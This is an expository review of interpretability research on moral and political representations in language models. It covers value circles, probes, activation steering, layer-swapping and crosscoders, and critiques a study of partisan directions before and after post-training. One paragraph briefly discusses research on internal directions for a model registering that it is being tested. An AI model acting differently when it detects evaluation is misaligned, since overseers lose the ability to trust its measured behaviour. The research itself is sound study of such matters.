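Abootorabi and colleagues' main experiment uses a theory with more detailed predictions. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. In the version with 20 values, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, so the predicted similarity of two values is

similarity = cos(18° × number of steps between them)

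This gives a prediction for each of the 190 pairs of values. In the base version of Qwen 3.5 9B, the rank correlation between predicted and measured similarities was 0.46 for differences of averages and 0.51 for a method based on a sparse autoencoder. The p-values for these correlations are far too small because their calculation assumes that the 190 pairs are independent, but all the pairs come from the same 20 directions. Many of the texts also expressed several values, which could make neighbouring directions similar. When the team favoured texts with a single value, the correlations fell but remained significant.

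*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) also found that related values had similar directions, as the theory predicts, but some values that should conflict, such as security and self-direction, had similar directions too.

The correlation with the circle almost disappeared when the team optimised directions to change the model's answers instead of computing them from differences in activations. In Qwen, the optimised directions still steered nearly as well, raising the share of answers in line with the target value by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 to 11.7 for the other methods. The gap was wider in Llama 3.1 8B. Two sets of directions can thus have similar effects on their targets but very different angles, so the angles depend on the method as well as the model.

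Abootorabi and colleagues also steered towards each value and measured the effect on the 19 others, a kind of test missing from Yu and colleagues' steering work. Directions that matched the circle tended to raise agreement with compatible values more than with opposing ones. Because the team first subtracted the average effect of steering towards each value and the average effect on each measured value, agreement with opposing values may also have risen, but by less. Even so, a single axis of approval could not easily produce this pattern.

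### Dilemmas and early training

If the foundations have separate directions, a conflict between two of them might appear as a mixture of both. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony, which sets care against authority. For each pair of foundations, a probe learned to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how much of the probe's direction lay in the plane of the two foundation directions:

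share = squared length of the projection onto the plane

A share of 1 would mean that the dilemma direction is entirely a mixture of the two foundation directions. At the best layer for each pair, the share averaged only 0.12, compared with 0.04 for planes of two unrelated foundations. The dilemma directions are therefore related to the matching foundations, but on average 88% of each dilemma direction is outside the plane of its two foundations.

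Reblitz-Richardson concludes that most of the rest represents the conflict, but the comparison between datasets suggests that the change of texts may explain it instead. The two directions for care had a cosine of 0.19, so only 0.19², or about 4%, of one lay along the other, even though no conflict was involved. The dilemmas were also short narratives, while the original sentences were plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson accepts that this difference probably contributes. Repeating the comparison with narratives about a single foundation would show how much of the rest is due to conflict.

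The study also followed the six directions through early pretraining. In the smallest model, the average cosine between them was 0.06 before training, 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.34 after 5,000, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. Some of the rise may come from better-estimated directions, because noise pushes cosines towards zero and the probes' average accuracy rose from 51% to 97% over the first 5,000 steps. The shared axis still appeared during early pretraining, so post-training cannot have created it.

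### Separate concepts and one mechanism of judgment

Yu and colleagues interpret their results as support for moral pluralism, the view that morality has several irreducible dimensions. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, similarly argue against a single good–bad dimension. They trained probes on five parts of the ETHICS benchmark, including justice, virtue and commonsense morality, and tested each probe on the other parts. Some transferred moderately well, but in Llama 3.3 70B a probe for commonsense morality was close to chance on justice. However, the parts involve different tasks, such as judging whether a character trait fits a person or whether a reason for treating someone differently is fair. The team also found that the probes relied partly on surface features of the templates, so poor transfer is weak evidence about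 moral concepts.

Liga and colleagues, by contrast, found one set of attention heads that contributes about equally to verdicts on morals, manners, prudence and taste. The two findings are compatible because the studies compare different things. In this invented example, each situation has three coordinates:

| Situation | Good or bad | Concerns care | Concerns manners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting a crying child | 3 | 2 | 0 |
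| Mocking a crying child | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| Avoiding the host at a party | −3 | 0 | 2 |

Yu and colleagues subtract a breach of convention from a moral violation. Mocking the child minus avoiding the host gives (0, 2, −2), which leaves only the difference in the kind of wrong. Liga and colleagues compare a better and a worse version of the same situation. Mocking minus comforting gives (−6, 0, 0), which isolates badness. A head that passes on the first coordinate, badness, would contribute to a negative judgment of both mocking the child and avoiding the host, while a classifier could still use the other two coordinates to tell them apart.

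Liga and colleagues' other results are consistent with this. In all 14 models they tested, adding one direction at the last token shifted moral, other normative and purely descriptive judgments. Removing the information about which standard applies slightly weakened moral verdicts, and that information would correspond to the other two coordinates.

Real models don't separate the coordinates as neatly as the table does, because the kind of wrong also affects how severe the verdict is. Liga and colleagues compared matched situations, such as leaving a child's seatbelt unfastened and leaving your own unfastened. The models judged harm to others clearly more severely than harm to oneself in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt ending, and clearly less severely in none.

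It is not known whether this shared good–bad direction is the axis that Reblitz-Richardson's six directions have in common. That study contrasted moral sentences with neutral ones, so its shared axis might indicate that a text is about morality, regardless of whether the conduct it describes is good or bad.

Separate directions also do little to settle the dispute between pluralists and those who reduce morality to harm. The second group can accept that people distinguish betrayal from cruelty and still think both seem wrong because both seem harmful. To test this in a model, one could push along a direction for harm and see whether verdicts on disloyalty change as much as verdicts on cruelty. In a more limited experiment, Reblitz-Richardson removed one foundation's direction at a time from the seven-billion-parameter model. This disrupted text about that foundation more than text about the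 others, but the experiment had no comparison with random directions and did not measure verdicts.

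## How to tell a new representation from a reused one

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B attacked Medicare for All, while the post-trained version described it neutrally. The post-trained version may still contain everything that led the base version to attack it. Because a change in behaviour doesn't show what changed inside a model, researchers compare the activations of the base and post-trained versions. Each method can detect some kinds of change and miss others.

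### Five possible changes

Suppose the base model's activations for conservative and liberal text lie some distance apart along a direction v. Post-training can affect such a representation in five ways:

- It can create the representation, if the base model had none.
- It can rescale it, so that the two kinds of text lie closer together or further apart along the same direction.
- It can rotate it, so that the same difference lies along another direction.
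- It can disconnect it from the output, so that the difference is still there but affects the answer less or not at all.
- It can connect it to the output, so that a difference the base model did not use begins to affect the answer.

In a toy model with a single direction, two numbers determine the effect on the answer. One is the strength of the representation, or the distance between the two kinds of text. The other is the readout weight, or how much the later layers change the answer per unit along the direction:

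effect on output = strength × readout weight

| Change | Strength, before → after | Readout weight, before → after | Effect on output, before → after | Strength after, measured along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created | 0 → 4 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 4 | no v to measure along |
| Connected | 4 → 4 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 4 | 4 |
| Rescaled | 4 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 4 → 1 | 1 |
| Disconnected | 4 → 4 | 1 → 0.25 | 4 → 1 | 4 |
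| Rotated, and the readout with it | 4 → 4 | 1 → 1 | 4 → 4 | 1 |

Cutting either factor to a quarter of its value has the same effect on behaviour, so the rescaled model and the disconnected one can't be told apart with any questionnaire. With the rotated model, a probe fitted to the base model would give the misleading result. The new direction has a cosine of 0.25 with v, so the probe would detect only a quarter of the original strength, even though the behaviour hasn't changed, because the readout moved too. If the readout had stayed where it was, the effect would have fallen to 1, and the behaviour would have matched that of the rescaled and disconnected models.

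Real post-training can do several of these things at once. Because a model has more than one readout, post-training might disconnect a partisan direction from the answer to "Do you agree?" without changing how that direction affects word choice in an essay.

### Fitting probes to both models

The simplest comparison is to fit one probe to the base model and another to the post-trained model, using the same texts and labels. If both probes succeed, post-training probably did not create the information. But success is easy when the probes are looking for a property of the input text. Laubrock trained probes to tell human-written from AI-written German texts, and a classifier that only counted words did as well or better. Any model that keeps track of the words in its prompt would pass such a test. If the probe fails on the base model, the information may still be present.

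The probe's AUC also doesn't measure the strength of a representation. If post-training shrinks both the distance between the parties and the spread within each party to a quarter of their original size, the AUC stays the same. Detecting rescaling requires comparing the distances themselves, and preferably also their ratio to the typical activation length, which can differ between the two models.

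The next step is to compute the cosine between the two probes' directions. This makes sense only because post-training starts from the base model's parameters, so the two residual streams start out with the same coordinates. The cosine also needs a reference value, since even two probes fitted to different halves of one model's data won't agree perfectly.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a case between new and reused. It compares directions for whether a model registers that someone is testing it, across the training stages of Olmo. The base model's direction had a cosine of 0.72 with those in the post-trained models at 7 billion parameters, and 0.83 at 32 billion. Among the post-trained stages, the cosines were at least 0.998. The paper describes this as post-training stabilising a direction that already existed. A cosine of 0.72 is far too high for unrelated directions,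 but it corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees, so the direction probably rotated somewhat between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning. Post-training also strengthened the signal more than its link to what the models wrote about being tested.

One can also apply a probe trained on one model to the other without refitting it. If it fails where the second model's own probe succeeds, that suggests a rotation, but success does not rule one out. Suppose the two classes are 4 standard deviations apart and the noise is equal in all directions. The second model's own probe then has an AUC of 0.998. A probe rotated 44 degrees from it (a cosine of 0.72) still separates the classes by 2.88 standard deviations, which lowers the AUC only to 0.98.

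A carried probe can also fail even if the difference between the parties hasn't moved. A trained probe's weights partly cancel noise that is correlated across coordinates, as in the worked example with angry tweets. If post-training changes those correlations, the old weights no longer cancel the noise. Carrying a difference of averages as well as a trained probe helps to distinguish this case from one where the difference between the parties has moved.

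### Truthfulness as a calibrating case

A useful first test of these methods, before applying them to politics, is a property that post-training should mostly preserve. Du and colleagues chose the truth of simple statements about facts such as which country a city is in. Their prompts contained four worked examples, which helps a base model answer "TRUE" or "FALSE" in the same way as a post-trained one.

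They first used activation patching to find where each model stores the relevant knowledge. They patched one token and layer at a time, on pairs of true and false statements that differed only in the subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and the same sentence with Paris. The resulting maps for base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B correlated at about 0.98 or more on all seven datasets. This slightly overstates the similarity, because the team set the lower half of each map to zero before comparing them. Single points still differed by up to half the scale, but the strongest effects were clearly in the same places.

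They then computed a direction in each model by taking the difference between its average activations on true and false statements, and applied both directions to the post-trained model. They always tested a direction on a dataset they hadn't used to compute it. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A steering effect of 1 would mean that adding or subtracting the direction completely reversed the model's answers.

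| Test statements | Accuracy, own direction | Accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical elements | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
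| Various facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction works about as well as the post-trained model's own for both classifying and steering. The steering result shows something a probe could not, that the post-trained model's later layers respond to the base model's direction. They would not have done so if post-training had created a new direction, rotated the old one a lot, or disconnected it. These results are good evidence of reuse, but the same team got a quite different result for refusal.

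Copying whole activations from the base model into the post-trained model almost always restored the answer, but copying them from the post-trained model into the base model often failed to. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and also develops new ones. The toy model shows how that could happen. Suppose the post-trained model's activation has a strength of 1 along v and 3 along a new direction, and its readout gives both a weight of 1. A base activation, with 4 along v, has an effect of 4 in the post-trained model. A post-trained activation has an effect of only 1 in the base model, whose readout does not include the new direction.

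The same asymmetry could arise without a new representation. If post-training cut the strength along v from 4 to 1 and raised the readout weight from 1 to 4, the post-trained model would behave as before. A base activation copied into it would have an effect of 16, more than enough, while a post-trained activation copied into the base model would have an effect of 1. Removing the component along v inside the post-trained model would distinguish the two explanations. The effect would fall from 4 to 3 if a new direction carries the rest, and to 0 if only the readout weight has risen. The asymmetry does not conflict with the stable truth direction, because a copied activation contains much more than its component along that direction.

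### Answers that don't follow the probe

Post-training greatly changed some models' truth judgments of negated statements. Laubrock gave six base models and their post-trained versions 748 pairs of statements like "The city of Bokaro is not in China", one true and one false in each pair. The table shows the study's sensitivity scores converted to AUC. For the answers, AUC is the chance that the model leans more towards "True" on a random true statement than on a random false one.

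| Model | Probe on the base model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Probes decoded the truth of the statements perfectly in every base model, while the answers of four base models fell short and those of Apertus were mostly the wrong way round. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, which have checkpoints for each stage, supervised fine-tuning repaired the answers. Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth and misread it, which would make this a case of connection. (The Gemma base models put only 18–25% of their probability on the two answer words here, so their figures are less reliable.)

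However, the probes could be perfect even if the base models represented only whether the city and the country belong together, and not the negation. Every statement in this set contains "not", so a statement is true exactly when the two do not belong together, and a probe could learn to reverse the sign. Another of Laubrock's results supports this explanation. A probe trained on the affirmative statements and tested on the negated ones had an AUC of 0.18 in the OLMo 2 base model and 0.16 in the Apertus base model, compared with 0.69 and 0.98 after supervised fine-tuning. It is therefore doubtful whether these two base models had combined the fact with the negation. A single probe trained on both kinds of statement would be a better test.

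Laubrock also traced where the repair appears by copying activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model at chosen tokens. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's tokens at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents the statement, and the base model's later layers could already use the changed representation. In Apertus, copying the statement's tokens never transferred more than 23%, and most of the improvement appeared at the tokens after the statement. From layer 16 on, those later tokens carried nearly all of the improvement in both models. "Fine-tuning repaired the readout" therefore describes Apertus fairly well, but omits the change in how OLMo 2 represents the statement.

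The authorship judgments are a clearer case of a changed readout, although post-training made those judgments worse on average. Laubrock measured how much a probe lost when moved between the base and the post-trained model, in units of d′, roughly the distance between the classes in standard deviations. At the tokens of the text, the average loss was at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the loss was 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. No model lost more than 0.16 at the text tokens even on the short chat messages, where the probes were not already nearly perfect and a loss would have been easier to see.

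A training experiment then showed that a small number of examples can connect such information to a model's answers. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 authorship judgments of news texts, with either correct or random labels. On new news texts, the AUC of the model's answers was 0.54 with random labels and almost 1 with correct ones. With correct labels, it was also 0.94 on newspaper articles from a different source. On chat messages, however, correct labels lowered the AUC from 0.44 to 0.34, because the features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chats. If political information behaves similarly, a small number of post-training examples could determine which way it shifts a model's answers, and in unfamiliar contexts the shift could be the opposite of what the developer wanted.

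### Swapping early and late layers

Since the two models have the same architecture, one can run the early layers of one and the late layers of the other. The five changes predict different behaviour for such hybrids. In the toy model, suppose the early layers produce the representation and the late layers contain the readout:

| Change | Base throughout | Base early, post-trained late | Post-trained early, base late | Post-trained throughout |
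|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Connected | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Rescaled | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Disconnected | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Rotated, and the readout with it | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The rotated case is the most striking, because the two original models behave identically while both hybrids fail.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, ran all four combinations on real models. For each prompt, Zhou found the first token on which the base and the post-trained model disagreed, and measured how far each combination favoured the post-trained model's choice (the difference between the two tokens' scores before the model converts them into probabilities). The quantity of interest is how much the post-trained late layers add after each kind of early layer:

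| Post-trained model | Added after base early layers | Added after its own early layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, a mathematics model, on mathematics prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |
| Five instruction-tuned models, average | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |

OpenMath2's late layers work just as well with the base model's early layers as with their own. In the toy model, connection and disconnection produce this pattern. In the instruction-tuned models, about two thirds of the late layers' effect depends on changes in the earlier ones, which fits creation or rotation better. When Zhou first aligned the two models' activations with the best-fitting rotation, the average difference hardly changed (from 1.609 to 1.615), so a rotation of the whole activation space isn't the explanation. But this check can't exclude the rotation of one particular direction, because a single direction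 has almost no influence on the best overall fit.

Zhou also built a case in which post-training must have created a new representation. Two copies of a base model learned to give identical answers in four formats. One copy learned to respond to ordinary instructions requesting a format, and the other to meaningless codes such as "::DAX::". The base model can't have known what the codes stood for, so the second copy had to learn to recognise them. Its late layers depended more on its own early layers than the first copy's did, by 5.56 points in Qwen3 4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, and the increase appeared in all six training runs. The test therefore responds to new representations as it should. But in absolute terms, two of the three Llama models that learned the codes had a negative difference, so a low value for a single model doesn't prove that its early layers learned nothing new.

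A hybrid also provides no evidence about the representation under study if activations from one model produce only incoherent text in the other. To guard against this, Laubrock checked that every hybrid could still predict ordinary text and that hybrids gave normal answers on a task where post-training had barely changed the model's behavior.

### Learning features from both models at once

The methods so far require a researcher to know which property to look for. A crosscoder does not. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models together, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, explain. For a given text, each feature j has one level of activity fⱼ, which both models share, and two directions, one per model:

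base activation ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + constant

post-trained activation ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(post) + constant

If a feature's direction has zero length in the base model but not in the post-trained one, the feature seems to exist only after post-training. Earlier researchers found many such features and took them for concepts learned in post-training. Minder and colleagues found 3,176 in their own standard crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, and show that most were artefacts of its penalty on activity. The penalty can remove small components, as in the earlier SAE example. If a feature contributes 1 to the post-trained activation and 0.1 to the base activation, and the penalty takes 0.2 off each, the base direction shrinks to zero and a rescaled feature looks new. In other cases, the crosscoder had used different features to describe the same concept in the base model.

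To detect these errors, the team measured how much each supposedly new feature helped to reconstruct the base model's activations. They also trained a second crosscoder that keeps only the most active features instead of penalising all of them, which removed most of the problem. Its new features included ones for questions about the model's own emotions, false statements by the user and several kinds of refusal. These features also affected behaviour. When the team fed base activations into the post-trained model's later layers, adding the half of the features most specific to that model closed 50% of the gap to its normal predictions over the first few words of the answer, compared with 6% for the least specific half.

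A new feature in a crosscoder does not prove that post-training created a new representation. Minder and colleagues point out that the method cannot distinguish a concept learned in post-training from an old one that has begun to respond to different texts. A crosscoder also cannot show by itself whether later layers have started or stopped using a representation, because it models only the activations and not what later layers do with them. If post-training rotates a feature, the crosscoder could show it as one feature whose directions in the two models have low cosine similarity, or as two separate features, one for each model.

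A crosscoder that finds nothing isn't strong evidence either. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several versions on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to behave in a known way. Crosscoders like Minder and colleagues' found the relevant feature in four or five of the ten, depending on a setting. A version that sets some features aside as shared by both models found it in six, and the paper's own method, which reserves capacity for differences between the models, found it in all ten. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead reserves some features for each model alone, and compares models from different developers, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. None of these studies looked for political leaning, which may be subtler than a deliberately trained behaviour.

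### Is post-training selection, creation or rotation?

Some researchers propose general accounts of post-training, which we could use to predict its effects on a model's politics before testing for them. According to the most popular account, post-training selects among things the base model can already do. In one version, the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training teaches it which format to use.

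Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the selection view a precise form. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, the ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model attacks Medicare for All 40% of the time and describes it neutrally 5% of the time. If the neutral answer's reward is higher by 3β, its odds against the attack rise by a factor of e³ ≈ 20, from 1:8 to about 2.5:1. The behaviour reverses although both answers were available from the start. An answer with a base probability of practically zero stays out of reach, and Li and Liu speak of creation only where training brings such answers within reach, for example through search, tools or new information.

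Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, offer perhaps the most surprising evidence for selection. They made thousands of versions of a model by adding random noise to all of its parameters, kept the 50 that did best on a task, and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, writing and chemistry. Random noise contains no information about chemistry, and picking one version out of 5,000 adds only about 12 bits, so versions with the ability must already have been close to the original model. However, some of the gain came from better formatting.

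In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training mainly selects and refines one of the characters that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. They cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base model also worked well on its post-trained version. Features for traits like sarcasm, which are active when people in ordinary text are sarcastic, also make the assistant sarcastic when researchers add them to the model's activations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete this account is.

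In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much has to be added to a model. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it with access to the model's parameters. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes achieved strong results on some tasks. But reaching the best scores from a base model could take programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. These figures are upper limits, because nobody can compute the shortest program.

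Even a very short program could contain a new political direction. A direction in 4,096 dimensions, stored at 16 bits per number, takes up about 8 kilobytes, so a 151-kilobyte program would have room for 18 of them. Post-training could therefore add little information overall and still create the one representation a researcher cares about.

The evidence that post-training creates new representations comes from more local findings. Du and colleagues' failed transfers into the base model, the new features that survived in Minder and colleagues' work and the dependence on altered early layers that Zhou found suggest that post-training does more than strengthen or weaken existing representations. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization spread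 a model's activations over more dimensions, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards concentrated them in fewer. The added dimensions could hold new representations, but they could equally reflect old ones becoming more visible. Opponents of the superficial alignment hypothesis add that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, which would be odd if training only had to bring out an existing ability.

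The rotation view comes from the parameters themselves. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, split each weight matrix W into a set of input directions V, a set of output directions U and a list of strengths Σ, known as singular values:

W = U Σ Vᵀ

They report that post-training multiplies nearly all the strengths by about the same factor α and applies nearly the same rotation Q to both sets of directions:

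W(post) ≈ α (UQ) Σ (VQ)ᵀ

He and Cao found the pattern after both instruction tuning and training on long chains of reasoning, but not when they compared two models with the same architecture and different pretraining data. They conclude that post-training reorients what pretraining built, and that the rotation encodes the semantic content of post-training.

Such a rotation can look dramatic when the matrix has hardly changed. Take a small matrix with strengths 1.01 and 1.00:

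| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 1.01, 0 | 1.01, 0.01 |
| Second row | 0, 1.00 | 0.01, 1.00 |

No output changes by more than 1% of the length of its input, but the input and output directions both undergo the same 32-degree rotation. This happens whenever two strengths are nearly equal, and in a matrix with thousands of them, neighbouring values are usually very close. The shared rotation may therefore be mostly a sign that post-training changes the weights very little. It doesn't show that the direction for truth or partisanship in the activations has rotated, and Du and colleagues found that the truth direction had not.

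The selection view is the best-supported account of behaviour, but it leaves open what happens to any one representation. A model can come to prefer a neutral answer that was always available because post-training weakened a partisan direction, disconnected it, or created a new direction for "this is a contested topic" that overrides it. Work on the representations of truth, being tested and refusal has already found three different results, so partisanship and moral judgment need separate tests.

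### What can distort a comparison

Chat templates are the most common problem. A post-trained model normally receives prompts with special markers around the user's and assistant's turns, but these markers mean little to a base model. In Minder and colleagues' crosscoder, 40% of the features specific to the post-trained model were active mainly on these markers. If a researcher gives the template only to the post-trained model, any difference may come from the prompt instead of the training. Laubrock therefore used the same plain prompt for both models in the main comparisons. However, a plain prompt is unusual for an assistant and may not bring out its normal behaviour. Running both models with both formats shows how much the format matters.

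A second distortion comes from fitting a probe to only one model. The other model's representation then tends to look weaker than it is, as the rotated case in the toy model shows. This is a concern for Tam's partisan axis, which Tam derived from the post-trained Llama and then applied to the base model. Fitting a probe to each model and testing it on the other would reveal the bias.

Labels can also favour one model. If they come from the post-trained model's choices, a probe on the base model has to predict another model's preferences, and may do worse just because the two models disagree. Labels written by an assistant such as GPT-4o may also fit post-trained models better. For a property of the text, such as its author's party, labels from outside both models avoid this problem. For a disposition, each probe needs labels from its own model's choices. These are hard to collect from a base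 model because it often doesn't answer the question.

Finally, a base model may not be a clean baseline, because some developers, including Olmo 3's, use assistant-style data in pretraining. Recent web text also contains many conversations with AI assistants. A direction found in such a base model may come from these texts. This might be one reason the Olmo 3 base model needed no repair on negated statements while the OLMo 2 base model did, though the two differ in many other ways. Where available, checkpoints from early in pretraining, before the developers added such material, would make a better baseline.

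## Political and moral directions before and after post-training

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam took the partisan direction found with congressional tweets and measured where 84 unfinished sentences fall along it in the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The sentences covered contested issues, historical events, science and everyday matters such as how to cook a steak. Tam concludes that post-training left the model's partisan structure in place but stopped it from affecting the output. That would be a disconnection in the previous section's terms, but the paper's data support the conclusion only weakly.

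### Compressed scores and inactive features

For each sentence, Tam recorded the activation at layer 18 in both models and projected it onto the partisan direction. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
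| Different SAE features active on the 84 prompts | 706 | 244 |

The base model's highest score came from the prompt "The Heritage Foundation promotes", about a conservative think tank, and its lowest from "The ACLU fights for", about a civil liberties organisation. It completed both in the organisation's own voice. The post-trained model described each organisation from the outside and listed its positions. The Heritage prompt alone contributes more than a quarter of the variance in the base model's scores, but without it the standard deviation would still be about 0.20, nearly three times the post-trained model's.

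Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, trained on the tweets, that represents each activation with 64 of its 32,768 features. Tam read the tweets that most strongly activated the features that best separated the parties, and picked out five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy of progressive laws. In the base model, these features were active on a few prompts. The anti-Biden feature was active on the Heritage prompt, and a feature for social justice advocacy was active on six prompts, including those about abortion and the ACLU but also those about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. In the post-trained model, none of the five features was active on any of the 84 prompts.

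The post-trained model's average score, 0.169, is on the Republican side even though Tam judged its text neutral. To explain this, Tam split the score into the SAE's constant vector (0.114), its features (0.041) and the reconstruction error (0.013). Most of the features' share came from a single feature for formal text with numbered points, a style Republicans used more often in these tweets. The constant can't be the average position of congressional tweets, as Tam interprets it, because Democratic tweets average −0.086 and Republican ones 0.080, which puts the overall average below 0.114. Tam's broader point that a positive score need not mean a conservative lean is still plausible, and it applies to the base model's scores too.

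### What the probe and the autoencoder were fitted to

Tam fitted the probe only to the post-trained model and acknowledges that the base model's scores therefore can't be read as partisan leanings. The base model's scores also span more than ten times the distance between the two parties' average tweets, which is 0.166. The Heritage prompt lies about 12 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet, so its score must reflect more than how conservative it is. Much of the spread may come from differences unrelated to partisanship between a finished tweet and a sentence that breaks off at "promotes". If the spread also shrinks along random directions, post-training has not compressed partisanship in particular.

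*The Neutral Mask* doesn't state which model's activations Tam used to train the autoencoder. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam trained autoencoders of the same size on the post-trained model, and the political features have the same numbers, such as 9036 for the anti-Biden feature. Since feature numbering is arbitrary, the autoencoder in *The Neutral Mask* is almost certainly one of these.

If so, the five features must be present in the post-trained model, because Tam identified them from tweets that activate them there. They registered as inactive on these 84 prompts, but this type of autoencoder sets every feature outside the 64 most active to zero, so a political feature that ranked 65th would look the same as one that didn't respond at all. The autoencoder also wasn't trained on the base model's activations, which may be why a social justice feature responded to a question about breakfast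 in that model.

The prompt format may explain more of the results than either of these problems. Given "Donald Trump's presidency was", the post-trained model began a new sentence with "Donald Trump's presidency, which lasted from January 20, 2017" instead of finishing the one it was given, as an assistant answering a user would. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the same model continued such sentences directly. Tam doesn't mention a chat template, but this difference suggests the post-trained model received one in the later paper.

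The template ends every prompt with the same marker, which opens the assistant's turn. If Tam read the activation at the last token, the post-trained model's 84 activations all came from that marker, while the base model's came from words like "promotes", "for" and "be". We would then expect the post-trained model to have more similar scores and fewer distinct features, whatever had happened to its politics. The marker could also explain why the feature for formal, numbered text contributed most to the score on 83 of the 84 prompts, since the model was about to write a structured answer. Running the base model with the template and the post-trained model without it would test this explanation.

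### Is the path to the output cut?

Tam's causal evidence comes from steering both models along two of the policy features, three style features and the full partisan direction. Tam used 12 prompts and five strengths from −6 to 6, which produced 360 texts per model. With the anti-Biden feature at strength 6, the base model called the federal government's diversity programs "a joke", while the post-trained model still explained what they were designed to achieve.

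The pushes changed the partisan score by exactly the same amount in both models. Tam takes this as a sign that the post-trained model's representations still respond and only its text does not. But the change is a matter of arithmetic:

change in score = strength × (feature direction · partisan direction)

This formula does not depend on the model, so the score would change by the same amount in a model with random parameters. The equality is therefore not evidence that post-training preserved anything.

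Tam's examples of steered text are also less clear than Tam's description of them. Tam shows three political examples at strength 6, and the base model changes its stance in only one, the text about diversity programs with the anti-Biden feature. With the progressive feature, the base model wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", but it began the same way without steering. It also defended the diversity programs both with and without the progressive feature. Tam gives no ratings of the 720 texts, so the size of the difference between the models is unknown.

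Steering along the policy features is also a weak test of the partisan direction. At strength 6, the anti-Biden feature changed the score by 1.46, while the full direction changed it by 12.00. The ratio of these changes, 0.12, is the cosine between the two directions. This is well above chance, but nearly all of the push was still at right angles to the partisan direction. One of the style features had a cosine of 0.11, so alignment with the partisan direction doesn't distinguish policy from style here.

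The full direction would be the natural test, but Tam reports only how adding it changed the scores, not what the models wrote. The change of 12.00 is about 72 times the distance between the parties' averages. (Adding 6 times a direction of length 1 should change the score by 6, so Tam may have used a different scale here, but even a change of 6 would be 36 times the distance.) Text written with so large a change would reveal little about how either model normally uses partisan information.

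There is already direct evidence that post-training did not cut the path from the political direction to the model's output. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam reversed the post-trained model's stance on Medicare for All by steering along the full direction, which would have had no effect if the path had been cut. *The Neutral Mask* cites this result to show that the model's neutrality is fragile.

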